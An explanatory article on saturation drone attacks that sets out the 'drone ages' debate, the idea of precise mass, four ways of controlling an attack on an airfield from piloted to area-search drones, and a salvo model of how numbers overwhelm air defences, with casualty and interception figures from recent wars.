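# Autonomy and human control in saturation drone attacks

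## What is a saturation drone attack, and what is the "third drone age"?

A saturation drone attack uses more uncrewed aircraft at once than the defence can engage. Some get through because the defender's radars, guns, missiles and crews are all busy, or because the ammunition has run out. The term describes the load on the defender and doesn't specify how the drones navigate, whether they communicate with one another, or who chose each drone's target. Pilots may steer every aircraft over a video link, or planners may fix the coordinates before launch, after which nobody steers. Software may also pick the target, and some writers expect this to become common enough to name a period after it, the "third drone age". Governments and researchers disagree about how much of the decision to use force must stay with a person when software picks the target.

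The word "drone" covers very different aircraft. The American Predator and Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 are medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which survey the ground for hours, fire missiles or drop bombs, and return to base. A first-person view (FPV) drone is a small craft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera, often straight into the target. A one-way attack drone is any uncrewed aircraft that carries its warhead into the target and is destroyed with it, such as Iran's Shahed-136. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can also wait over an area until a target appears.

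Armies also buy commercial quadcopters in bulk and expect to lose them. James Patton Rogers, a historian of precision warfare at Cornell University, told Veterans Radio in 2024 that Ukraine had bought around 60% of the world's supply of DJI Mavics, a popular Chinese-made line. He also cited an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 commercial drones a month.

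### A crowd, a salvo, a swarm and an autonomous weapon

The number of drones in an attack means little without the period over which they fly. Rogers recalled that Islamic State had flown as many as 83 drones within 24 hours during the American-led campaign against it, but perhaps ten at a time. A gun crew has to deal with the number in the air at once. A salvo is a group of weapons launched together, whether or not they coordinate in flight. The drones in a swarm exchange information and adjust their behaviour to one another. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action.

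These properties vary independently. Fifty one-way attack drones with fixed coordinates can saturate a defence without communicating with each other. One loitering munition that homes on whatever radar it detects is an autonomous weapon but not a swarm. A swarm may divide a search area among its members and still hold fire until a person approves each strike. A treaty on swarms would therefore not cover the single loitering munition, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the fifty pre-programmed drones.

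Most of the attacks that newspapers call swarms are salvoes. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares a true swarm to a school of fish or a pack of wolves, and concluded at the time of publication that none yet existed on the battlefield. It also notes that the distinction is not always clear, since one application can send commands to many drones that do not coordinate among themselves, which is probably what happened in the Yemeni rebel attacks of 2019. Rogers took the same view in 2024. He saw "multi-drone deployments" in the tens, which attackers used to deplete air defences so that the rockets or missiles that followed had a better chance of getting through. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* draws a similar contrast between recent Iranian and Ukrainian attacks, which relied on mass and audacity, and an American research programme, OFFSET, which aims to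 let one pilot steer 250 drones through a mock city.

Some systems fall between the two. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* points out that a salvo under one operator can already respond to jamming automatically, for example by rerouting or turning back, and that this is not technically hard. The Bulletin's verdict may also be out of date. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article, Ukrainian squads of drones running software from a company named Swarmer decide among themselves which will attack first and when. The article uses the word "experiments" in its headline but "battlefield staple" in its first sentence, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. If the article is right, real swarms are already in use, but in groups too small for a saturation attack.

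### The steps of a strike

A drone strike passes through six steps, and a person or a machine can perform each of them:

- Navigate: bring the weapon to the area.
- Search: look for objects that might be targets.
- Identify: work out what an object is, for instance a rocket launcher or a farm lorry.
- Select: decide that this particular object is the one to hit.
- Engage: release the weapon, or dive.
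- Assess: look at the result and decide whether to strike again.

Autopilots have long handled navigation, and nobody considers a drone an autonomous weapon just because it has one. The common phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's control over selecting and engaging targets. A person is in the loop if no strike goes ahead without their approval, even if software found and proposed the target. A person is on the loop if the software selects and engages targets unless the person stops it, which requires a working radio link and enough time to react. A person is out of the loop if they can neither approve nor stop the strike.

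Pre-programmed drones do not fit this scheme well. A person identifies and selects the drone's target before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But there may be no way to call it back once it is in the air, and in that sense humans are out of the loop.

### Where the three ages come from

Rogers developed most of the scheme of drone ages. His chapter *What is ‘The Second Drone Age’?*, in a handbook on drone warfare that he edited, defines the first age by the monopoly that the United States and its Western allies held over MALE drones. In the radio interview, he tied that age mainly to the Obama administration. By his figure, improvised bombs were then causing 60% of American military casualties, and drones let the United States hunt militants in Somalia, Yemen, Pakistan and elsewhere with fewer soldiers on the ground. Only core allies such as Britain and France could get the technology.

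"Monopoly" is a little strong, because Romaniuk and Burgers, in a 2021 article for E-International Relations, put Israel alongside the United States at the head of a first wave of drone proliferation, with other suppliers making up a second. They divide the history by who supplies drones, while Rogers divides it by who has them, but both accounts agree on the main point that a small group lost its exclusive hold on drones.

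The second age is the period after that loss. The phrase became widely known through Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who reported on armed drones to the UN Human Rights Council in 2020. She did not claim to have coined it. In a passage reproduced by the UK Defence Journal, she refers to "what has been called" the second drone age, and a footnote in her report cites a May 2019 Intercept article about Turkey. As evidence, she pointed to the wide range of states and armed groups flying increasingly advanced drones, and to January 2020, when a state first used an armed drone against a senior official of another state in a third country.

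Rogers (2021), in *Future Threats*, gave nearly the same definition, describing the global spread of military drones and weaponised commercial ones. The two definitions should not count as independent findings, because Rogers and Callamard wrote a joint article on the subject, which the University of Southern Denmark (2021) summarised, and Rogers has described working with the special rapporteur's office.

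The joint article counted at least 102 countries that had acquired military drones and around 57 non-state groups that had used drones in combat. By 2024 Rogers put the figures at 113 countries and at least 65 non-state groups with access to weaponised drones. Because the two counts use different criteria, the rise from 102 to 113 is not a reliable measure of growth. The list of actual users was much shorter in 2020. The International Bar Association's *UN report*, a news item on Callamard's findings, names eleven states that had operated military drones since 2015, along with the forces of Khalifa Haftar in Libya, which carried out more than 600 strikes.

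The third age was a forecast from the start. In winter 2020 The Ploughshares Monitor's *The third drone age* (2020), from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, described a next stage in which drones "have significant autonomy" and placed it "still some time in the future". The worry was that swarms and smarter munitions would blur an accepted distinction, between autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous drones that leave the key decisions about targets to people. Rogers later wrote an essay with the title "The Third Drone Age: Visions Out to 2040" for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. (He told his radio host that he might be the only person to have written on the third age so far. Ploughshares had got there first.)

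The two accounts of Rogers's idea differ in emphasis. The editors of the CIGI series, in an introduction that The Living Library reprints, present the essay mainly as a warning about the spread of drones. They say that drones help weaker forces against stronger ones, that Western missions against insurgents will get harder, and that future wars will probably be drone wars "whether these drones are autonomous systems or not". In the interview, Rogers gave two criteria for the third age: drones will operate in every domain (in the air, on the ground, on and under the sea, and underground), and people will be on the loop or outside it altogether.

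By the first criterion, the third age had largely begun when Rogers spoke. He listed drone boats that had sunk Russian warships, tracked vehicles that had carried wounded soldiers off the battlefield, and Israeli drones that had explored tunnels in Gaza. The second criterion matters more morally, but Rogers uses "on the loop" in an unusual way. His example is an operator in charge of 10, 20 or 100 drones, which find targets on their own and send back the data for the operator to check before approving a strike. That operator would usually be called "in the loop", because the drones can't strike without approval. Only his other example, a drone that picks from a preset list of target types and strikes unaided, is clearly an autonomous weapon. In part of Rogers's third age, therefore, a person still approves every strike, though that person may be very busy.

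The scheme also uses two different criteria, separating the first age from the second by who possesses drones and the second from the third by how they are controlled. Both changes can happen together, and Rogers's handbook chapter already includes "increasingly autonomous systems" in the second age. The handbook is also tentative about the boundary. Its last part is headed "A Third Drone Age?", while Rogers's publisher advertises the book with a reference to the "coming" third age. It seems best to treat the third age as a hypothesis about how control is developing, which evidence from particular wars can support or weaken.

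### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran had shown a change in the character of warfare, which he called the era of "precise mass". An article in War on the Rocks defines it by uncrewed systems that are comparatively cheap, highly accurate and deployable at scale. Castagnoli (2025), who credits much the same definition to Horowitz and his co-author Schwartz, adds that armed forces no longer have to choose between precision and scale. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient*, Horowitz holds that precision has become cheap enough to bring back large numbers of weapons, which many people had predicted precise weapons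 would make unnecessary.

The Houthis in Yemen are the standard example. They attacked shipping in the Red Sea with Shahed-136 drones and their own derivatives. According to the War on the Rocks article, these attacks cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. In *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn extend the argument to the Iran war of 2026 and expect the use of cheap drones in large numbers to become a regular feature of warfare.

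Precise mass and the third drone age are overlapping but distinct ideas. A Shahed flying to coordinates that a planner entered is an example of precise mass, but a person chose its target. An expensive stealth aircraft that chose its own targets would meet Rogers's criterion, which concerns control, but not Horowitz's, which concerns cost. Horowitz names artificial intelligence as an ingredient of precise mass, but his thesis would hold even if human planners still chose every target. Precise mass is the more useful idea for explaining why saturation attacks have become so common, but it barely covers who chooses the targets.

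Precise mass is also loosely defined, with no threshold for "cheap" or "accurate." *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article from December 2025, criticizes Horowitz's Foreign Affairs essay on precise mass for describing the spread of the technology without explaining how it affects the role of mass on the battlefield.

### How new is any of this?

Drones are "almost as old as aviation itself" (Fontanellaz, 2026, *Why do big drones still matter?*), and Boyle, in *The Age of the Drone*, describes a century of innovation behind current ones. Rogers himself says remote-controlled vehicles built to explode under tanks go back to the Cold War, if not the Second World War. So the "first" drone age can only mean the first in which drones led a great power's use of force.

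Saturation was also a Cold War tactic. Naval planners worried about how many anti-ship missiles, arriving together, would exhaust a fleet's defences, and the Army War College article connects today's cheap drones with the salvo equations that the American naval tactician Wayne Hughes devised for missile combat between ships. Saturation therefore cannot mark a new age. This does little to weaken Rogers's argument, which never used saturation as a criterion, and it somewhat supports Horowitz's, because a tactic that once required a superpower's missile budget is now within reach of the Houthis.

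Weapons that choose their own targets are not new either. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar emissions, dates from the twentieth century. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, allowed for such exceptions when he wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today". A third age therefore has to mean that such weapons are common, and well into the 2020s observers did not find that they were. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the remaining technical step as small, yet Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, were still asking in January 2026 why full autonomy had not appeared.

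The best-developed objection is to the idea that drones have revolutionized war. Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones were used heavily. They found that drones had not tilted the balance towards the attacker, narrowed the gap between strong and weak, or ended close combat. *Why drones have not revolutionized war* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), a fuller version of the study, explains the result by a "hider-finder" competition. Aircraft try to avoid detection while air defences try to find them, and forces on the ground try to hide from the aircraft. The paper argues that drones remain vulnerable in this contest and also need costly equipment and trained operators. An article in Lawfare applies the argument to Ukraine and quotes a Ukrainian pilot who put the chance of losing an American Gray Eagle drone to Russian air defences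 at 90%.

That argument is convincing for MALE drones, the aircraft of the first age, but it applies poorly to saturation attacks. A Gray Eagle is useful only if it stays hidden, whereas an attacker who sends a hundred one-way drones expects the defence to find most of them and relies on the rest getting through. The three wars used to test the argument also ended, or had their main phase, before Russia and Ukraine began using cheap one-way drones in large numbers.

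Later evidence from Ukraine has not settled the matter. CNAS (2024) reported that drones there remained mostly human-piloted, were not broadly networked and had localised effects, and that neither side gained a decisive edge because each quickly copied the other. But the Hoover Institution argues from the same war that even fairly cheap systems can reshape a battlefield if an army uses them at scale and can replace and adapt them fast enough. Hinote and Ryan (2024) hold that uncrewed aircraft transform war only in combination with digital command systems and networks of civilian and military sensors. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, accept that drones are lethal but ask how much of the apparent change comes from armies that manoeuvre badly. *The drone revolution?* argues that most studies of whether drone campaigns work concern American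 interventions, which are too narrow a set of cases to predict what drones will do in other countries' wars.

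## What does a person still decide in each kind of attack?

The dispute over whether drones have changed war is mostly about numbers and cost, so resolving it would not show what people still decide in an attack. The four examples below keep the target the same and vary only the method of control. The target is a military airfield with bombers parked in the open, a fuel store, and a public road running along the fence. Its air defences can engage perhaps a dozen drones at a time, and the attacker sends forty. Some drones get through in every example, but the last human decision comes at a different moment in each.

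### A pilot for every drone

In the piloted attack, forty people each fly one FPV drone. An autopilot may keep the drone level, but the pilot finds the row of bombers on the live video, checks that they are bombers, picks one and steers into it. The pilot can turn away until just before impact.

Ukraine came close to this on 1 June 2025 with Operation Spider's Web, when its security service, the SSU (or SBU), launched 117 small drones at Russian air bases from lorries parked nearby. According to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, operators outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks. Autopilot software kept each drone stable while it waited for delayed commands. The SSU says its best operators gathered at a control point for the attack.

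Accounts differ on how much of the flying people did. The defence publisher Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control only once the drones had reached their mission areas. It also quotes the security service as saying that some drones lost signal and continued along a preplanned course "using artificial intelligence". Scientific American reports that when the link failed, onboard software trained on images of bombers took over, and the drone struck once its camera picture matched a bomber. CSIS thinks software probably helped with the aiming but found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, says the operation "relied heavily on human direction".

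The security service's statement is decent evidence that the drones had a backup for lost links, but weaker evidence that software chose among aircraft. Even if Scientific American is right, people had already picked the airfields and the types of bomber. Software would have picked only the individual aircraft, and only for the drones that lost contact.

### A salvo sent to fixed coordinates

In the pre-programmed attack, planners study images of the airfield, record the positions of the fuel store and the hangars, and load a route into each drone. A launch crew then fires all forty. Nobody pilots them, and human involvement usually ends at launch.

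Iran's Shahed-136 is the standard weapon for this kind of attack. According to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, it is about 3.5 metres long, weighs 200 kg, flies at roughly 180 km per hour and carries a payload of 20 to 50 kg, with estimates of its range running from 1,000 to 2,500 km. It follows a list of waypoints, using a motion sensor and a satellite-navigation receiver to stay on course. Scientific American reports that the usual version can neither report back nor receive a new course, and the Open Source Munitions Portal says nobody can pilot it remotely. Iran Watch, which tracks Iranian weapons programmes, leaves most Iranian one-way attack drones off its list of loitering munitions because their operators fix the target before flight.

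A person chose every target in this attack as a set of coordinates. The drone will dive on those coordinates whether or not the bomber is still parked there, so it is useful mainly against things that cannot move. The choice can also be hours old by the time the drone arrives. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones on a 1,700-kilometre journey to Israel, which takes over nine hours at 180 km per hour. The Shaheds could not change course in response to anything that happened on the way.

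A saturation attack doesn't need drones that select their own targets. CSIS reports that in the 2026 war, Iran used thousands of drones on pre-programmed paths to overwhelm air defences, especially along the Persian Gulf coast.

### Drones locked onto marked objects

In the marked-target attack, the drones arrive near the airfield, and an operator uses their camera images to mark the bombers to hit. The operator then releases the drones, which steer themselves over the last stretch (terminal guidance). This method splits the work between person and machine more evenly than the others do.

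InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian-language version of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration in August 2026 on a farm in Maryland. Auterion, an American company that makes software and onboard computers for drones, flew five quadcopters towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera and selected five different patches of pixels on the tank. He then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the remaining 200 metres without him, each tracking its own patch, and hit the side of the tank one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had driven off. They carried chalk instead of explosive.

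The operator decided what to hit, where on the tank each drone should strike, and when to release the drones, leaving the software to work out only how to get there. This kind of tracker doesn't need to identify a tank, because a person has already done so. It only has to keep a patch of the image in view.

The five weapons required only one decision about a target. A picture published by Janes shows an operator marking four separate vehicles with the same company's software during an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, which means four decisions before the drones engaged. Auterion (2026) reported a live-fire test in Florida the following January, in which one operator commanded three drones against three targets (inflatable tanks, by Bloomberg's account). The number of drones per operator doesn't show how many decisions the operator made about targets. An operator attacking our airfield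 could send all forty drones at one bomber after a single decision, or at forty different objects after forty decisions, perhaps made in a hurry.

### Drones sent to find a class of object

In the area-search attack, a commander draws a boundary around the airfield, names a class of object such as "bombers" or "military vehicles", and launches the drones. Software then searches the area, compares camera images with its model of the class, chooses particular objects and strikes them. The commander may never see the aircraft that the drones destroy. Only this kind of attack uses autonomous weapon systems in the full sense.

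A Pentagon trial shows one way autonomous target selection could go wrong. It was part of Swarm Forge, a competition in which 27 companies, including Auterion, are developing autonomous swarms. In a test in June 2026, according to InternetUA's translation, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic setting. Some of them, from companies that a Pentagon official would not name, proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated operating area. Commanders rejected the proposals. The official thought the software had made the mistake because its developers had trained it to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

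A person in an area-search attack mainly controls the class of object and the boundary, and in this test the software's proposals got both wrong. Nothing happened because people checked the proposals. Strictly, the trial was not an area-search attack, since commanders had to confirm each target. The official described them as above the loop, somewhere between in and out, but that requirement put them in the loop. Without it, the same software would presumably have attacked the pickups. The incident shows that a boundary drawn on a map limits an attack only if the software stays within it, though one incident with unnamed products is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

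### Who performs each step

| Step | Piloted | Pre-programmed | Marked target | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot, with an autopilot | Machine, on a route that planners set | Machine or operator | Machine |
| Search | Pilot | Planners, before launch | Operator, through the drone's camera | Machine |
| Identify | Pilot | Planners, before launch | Operator | Machine |
| Select | Pilot | Planners, before launch | Operator | Machine, within a class and area that a person set |
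| Engage | Pilot | Machine, at fixed coordinates | Machine, after the operator's release | Machine |
| Assess | Pilots and commanders, from video | Staff, later, mostly from other sources | Operator, if a camera is still watching | Machine or staff, depending on the link |
| Last human decision | Moments before impact | At launch, perhaps hours before impact | At release, seconds before impact | At launch, before anyone knows which object the drones will hit |

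Target selection is the most important step. In the piloted, pre-programmed and marked-target attacks, a person decides what each drone will strike. In the area search, a person decides only what kind of target may be struck and where, and software chooses the specific targets. The Shahed is the clearest example of a drone that flies without anyone steering it but does not choose its own target.

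A target chosen by a person is not necessarily chosen carefully or with up-to-date information. A planner who fixed the coordinates nine hours ago knows where the warhead will land but not who will be standing there. A commander who releases search drones over a fenced airfield for ten minutes doesn't know which bomber they will hit, but may have a much better idea of what is inside the fence at that moment. The pre-programmed salvo could easily be the more dangerous of the two attacks for bystanders. Human selection still matters because it affects who can explain a mistake. If a Shahed hits the wrong building, the person who chose that building can be asked why. If a search drone hits the wrong lorry, the commander can explain the class of target and the boundary of the search area, but the reason it hit that particular lorry lies somewhere in the software.

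### Crew, links, recall and records

Piloted attacks need many people. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist. At that rate, forty drones could need as many as 240 people. In a pre-programmed salvo, the work shifts to planners and launch crews, who can finish before the first drone is in the air. Marked-target systems need fewer pilots. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but it is harder to say how many one person can properly supervise. An area search could in principle need the fewest people during the attack itself.

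The attacks also depend on radio to different degrees. An FPV pilot needs a continuous link, which makes the drones vulnerable to jamming, as Horowitz and Kahn note in an article republished by Asia Times. Fibre-optic cable avoids the jamming but limits the range to about 20 km. The original Shahed needs no link to a pilot. The analyst Fabian Hinz explains in Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* that this is why such drones can fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres, while most operator-guided loitering munitions without relays reach a few tens. A marked-target drone needs its link until the operator has chosen the target, and an area-search drone may not need one after launch. Jamming and distance therefore both give attackers a reason to move away from piloted drones.

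Recall depends on the same link. A pilot can abandon an attack at any time, but nobody can call back an ordinary Shahed. An operator who has released drones 200 metres from a tank has at most a few seconds to stop them, so even a working stop button would not help much. In an area search, someone may have many minutes to intervene, provided the designers built in a way to do it and the radio still works. The outcome also depends on what a drone is programmed to do when it loses contact. If it aborts the attack, the attacker loses a drone. If it carries on and selects a target using stored images, as Scientific American says of Spider's Web, jamming turns a piloted attack into something close to an area search, and whoever wrote that rule accepted this in advance.

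If a bus breaks down on the public road next to the fuel store after launch, a pilot who notices it can turn away or choose a bomber farther off. The pre-programmed drone hits the fuel store regardless. The marked-target operator can hold back if the bus arrives before release, but after that, nothing in the drone's tracking of the tank wall would make it react to a bus. The area-search drone adapts best to changes that matter to the attacker. If the bombers have moved, it can look for them, which neither a Shahed nor a human planner nine hours earlier could do. Its response to the bus is harder to predict, because it depends on whether someone built the software to recognise buses and treat them as a reason not to strike.

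The records left after an attack are also uneven. A piloted attack leaves video and a pilot who remembers what was on the screen, which is usually more than the other methods provide, but the attacker holds the footage and decides what to release. Horowitz and Kahn report that in March 2026 an Iran-backed militia struck a parked American medical helicopter near Baghdad with FPV drones and published the drone's footage with the red crosses blurred out. Video doesn't settle the count of losses either. The SSU claims 41 aircraft for Spider's Web, while Scientific American reports that conservative counts put the bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

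For a pre-programmed salvo, the best evidence is the debris and the route file, if investigators can get it. Some Russian Shaheds now carry mobile-phone modems, and Hinz thinks they probably transmit position, speed and altitude, which would help Russia work out where each one ended up. That data would show where a drone went but not why a planner sent it there. The marked-target method could in theory leave the clearest evidence of a human decision, because the system could save an image of the screen at the moment the operator chose the target. An area search leaves the commander's instructions and whatever the drones transmitted before they exploded. A one-way drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, so unless it transmits a log of what it detected and how it classified each object, investigators may have nothing left to examine.

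### Why "swarm" and "AI drone" don't settle it

The word "swarm" describes only how drones coordinate. In the classic demonstration, in October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake in California. The US Department of Defense announced that the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". William Roper, who directed the office responsible, said that every drone communicated with every other, that "the swarm has no leader", and that it could adjust as drones joined or dropped out. Auterion's five quadcopters ten years later did have a lead drone, at least in the sense that the operator chose the aim points through its camera.

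Drones can coordinate without a leader by following simple rules. According to Scientific American, most experimental swarms build on a 1987 model by the computer-graphics researcher Craig Reynolds, in which each simulated bird follows three rules: stay near the others, don't collide with them, and match their speed. The birds form a flock even though none of them has a plan for it. These rules don't cover what to attack. The behaviours announced for Perdix did not include a strike, and Roper's office insisted that humans would always be in the loop of the networks it had in mind.

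Weapons can also divide up targets without choosing them. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can be fired in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target and the second takes the next. Russian V2U drones do something similar by watching each other's coloured wings, so a drone that sees the one ahead miss can take over its target. If a drone only loses sight of the one ahead, it may go before its turn and lead the drones behind it to follow. Auterion says its software reassigns a target when the drone assigned to it is lost. If a person marked all the targets, that choice still stands and reassignment changes only which drone attacks each one, but if the drones found the targets themselves, reassignment is part of an autonomous attack.

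Two news reports describe the human role in using Swarmer's software very differently. The Cipher Brief presents the software, which Ukrainian units had used more than 100 times in groups of three to eight drones, as part of a shift to operations "with humans almost entirely out of the loop". In The Straits Times's account of the software's first reported success, one operator used a scout drone to find a target, which two bomber drones then engaged automatically. By that account, a person picked the target, so the attack belongs in the same category as Auterion's tank example.

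The term "AI" is no more precise, because it can refer to software that holds a drone level, navigates without satellites, tracks a marked patch of pixels, proposes targets or selects them. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told Bloomberg that drones with his company's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of strikes had used automatic target recognition. He also said that a human commander always checks a target found by the software before a drone may strike, although the technology could already work without that check. These figures come from a company that sells the technology, and a representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg he was unable to comment. Even if the figures are right, the 6,000 strikes were not 6,000 uses of autonomous weapons as governments usually mean the term.

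The model of a drone does not always show whether a person is steering it. By mid-2025 Russia had begun fitting some of its Geran-2s, its version of the Shahed-136, with thermal cameras and radios that pass signals from one drone to the next, which let an operator steer them. Hinz cites a reported strike on a moving train in December 2025, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates could hardly have hit except by luck. On 29 September 2026 Russia released footage of an operator-controlled Geran-5, a newer jet-powered drone, attacking a business centre in Kyiv. In the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'*, a source in Ukraine's defence ministry said that Russia's long-range drones were now operating "essentially like FPV drones". OSMP's statement that nobody can pilot a Shahed remotely is still true of the original design, but no longer of the whole family.

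People under attack often can't tell which kind of attack it is. The Straits Times reports that in March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow stretch of front, and adds that swarms may have played a role. A few hundred pilots, a large pre-programmed salvo or a handful of operators marking targets could have looked much the same from the ground.

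## How do numbers overwhelm a defence, and must the defender automate too?

Forty incoming drones put the same load on an airfield's defenders whether pilots, planners or software chose the targets. How many get through depends on a few limits that every air defence has.

The time a defender has to respond depends on how far away it detects a drone. Radar works in straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth hide a low drone until it is fairly close. The Shahed-136 flies at 180 km per hour, or three kilometres a minute, so a crew that first detects one 30 km away has ten minutes, and a gun with a range of two kilometres has only the last 40 seconds. Each radar can guide only a limited number of missiles at once, and each gun can fire at only one drone at a time. Launchers hold a fixed number of rounds, and reloading a large one can take longer than the raid lasts. Missile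 stocks in the depot, and the money to replace them, matter less on a single night than over a campaign of weeks.

### The salvo model

The standard way to reason about how numbers overwhelm a defence comes from naval warfare. Older combat models treated a battle as two continuous streams of shells. Wayne Hughes replaced the streams with pulses, because ships had come to fight with guided missiles that arrive together. He set out the model in a report (Hughes, 1992) and then in a journal article, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995). The central idea, as his student Jeffrey Cares put it, is that effective combat power is "the attacker's pulse minus the defender's actions", as recorded in a U.S. Naval Institute article (1991). The damage depends on how that remainder compares with the target's staying power, the number of hits it can take before it is out of action.

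The defender loses (αA − zB) / x ships, where A is the number of attacking ships, α is the number of accurate missiles each fires, B is the number of defending ships, z is the number of those missiles each stops, and x is the number of hits needed to sink or disable one ship. Suppose three attackers fire eight missiles each at four defenders, each defender can stop five, and two hits sink or disable a ship. The defenders stop 20 of the 24 missiles, and the other four sink or disable two ships. With a fourth attacker, 12 missiles get through, enough to sink or disable six ships, which is more than the defender has.

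The drone version needs one change to account for both a defence's capacity and its success rate. For example, a defence might be able to engage 40 drones and stop 90% of those it engages.

| Drones launched | Engaged | Stopped | Get through | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| 60 | 40 | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 80 | 40 | 36 | 44 | 55% |

Doubling the attack from 40 drones to 80 raises the average number that get through from four to 44. The defence can engage only 40 drones and stops 90% of them, so each drone up to the fortieth adds a tenth of a hit on average, and each one after that adds a whole hit. The defender should therefore buy more capacity rather than a higher success rate. Against 80 drones, a perfect success rate with the same capacity would still let 40 through, while doubling the capacity at 90% would let eight through.

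The sum assumes that all the drones arrive at once, that the defence has one layer, and that there are no decoys. If the 80 drones come as two groups of 40 with time to reload in between, eight get through instead of 44. Real defences have layers, and a second layer identical to the first would also cut the 44 to eight, provided the survivors of the first layer don't swamp the second. Decoys help the attacker. If half of the 80 are unarmed decoys that the defence can't distinguish from armed drones, it wastes about half its shots, and about 22 of the 40 armed drones get through. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations*, which applies Hughes's equations to fleets, also counts the defender's decoys and jamming, which draw incoming weapons away.

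The outcome also depends on aim, because two crews may fire at the same drone while another flies past, and a drone that gets through may still miss. The basic model also leaves out chance, which Armstrong (2005) added in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*. In the small example, if each of 40 drones has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, four get through on average, but eight or more do in about one raid in 24.

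### What happened in the large raids

The published figures come almost entirely from governments at war, and they count different things.

| Attack | Who counted | Launched or detected | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, 7 September 2025 | Ukraine's Air Force | About 810 drones and decoys | 747 | More than 50 hits |
| Iran on the UAE, 28 February 2026 | UAE defence ministry | 209 | 195 | 14, some into the sea |
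| Iran on the UAE, 28 February to 3 March 2026 | UAE defence ministry | 812 | 755 | 57 |
| Russia on Ukraine, 24 March 2026 | Ukrainian officials | 948 | No total | Several direct hits |
| Ukraine on Russia, 16 November 2026 | Russian defence ministry | No total | 1,336 | No total |

The Ukrainian figure for the September 2025 raid, then the war's largest, includes both drones that crews shot down and drones that jamming threw off course. For March 2026, Associated Press' *Russia* (2026) reported 948 drones and 34 missiles within 24 hours. That averages about 40 drones an hour across all of Ukraine, which might not saturate any defence, but the drones came in bursts. Ukrainian officials said that they crossed the border in large coordinated groups, according to Gamereactor's *Russia launches the largest drone assault on Ukraine*, and the Air Force counted 556 of them in daylight, an unusual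 time for a Russian raid.

The Emirati numbers come closest to a test of the model. On the first day, 6.7% of the detected drones got past the defence, by the ministry's count in Binnie (2026), *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success*. The ministry's running total on 3 March, in Binnie (2026), *UAE reports more than 1,000 Iranian attacks*, implies 7.1% for the following days. A defence over its capacity should let through a rapidly growing share, and this share hardly changed, so the UAE as a whole was probably not saturated. At about 200 drones a day, that steady share was still enough to let 57 drones into the country in four days. A single radar or base may have had more than it could handle, but national totals would not reveal this. The ministry's categories also changed between the two counts. The first listed some drones as having fallen into the sea, but the later total has no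 such column for drones.

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of CNAS gives totals of 4,400 drones and over 2,200 missiles for the whole war, from 28 February to 8 April. The Washington Institute also gives about 4,400 drones, citing "various sources" and including launches by Iran's proxies, so the two figures may well share an origin. It estimates that Iran and its proxies launched 85–90% of the drones in the first two to three weeks, which works out at about 180 to 280 a day early on and fewer than 40 a day later. Iran mixed the drones with ballistic and cruise missiles, which put demands on several parts of a defence at once.

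Interceptions are harder to add up. Scharre writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 missiles and drones. That figure must either be too low for the whole war or date from early in it, because the UAE alone claimed to have engaged 2,256 drones by 8 April, though not necessarily to have stopped them all (Lacsina 2026, *UAE air defences intercept 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones*). CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says only that the interception rate "appears high", based on claims by two Gulf states.

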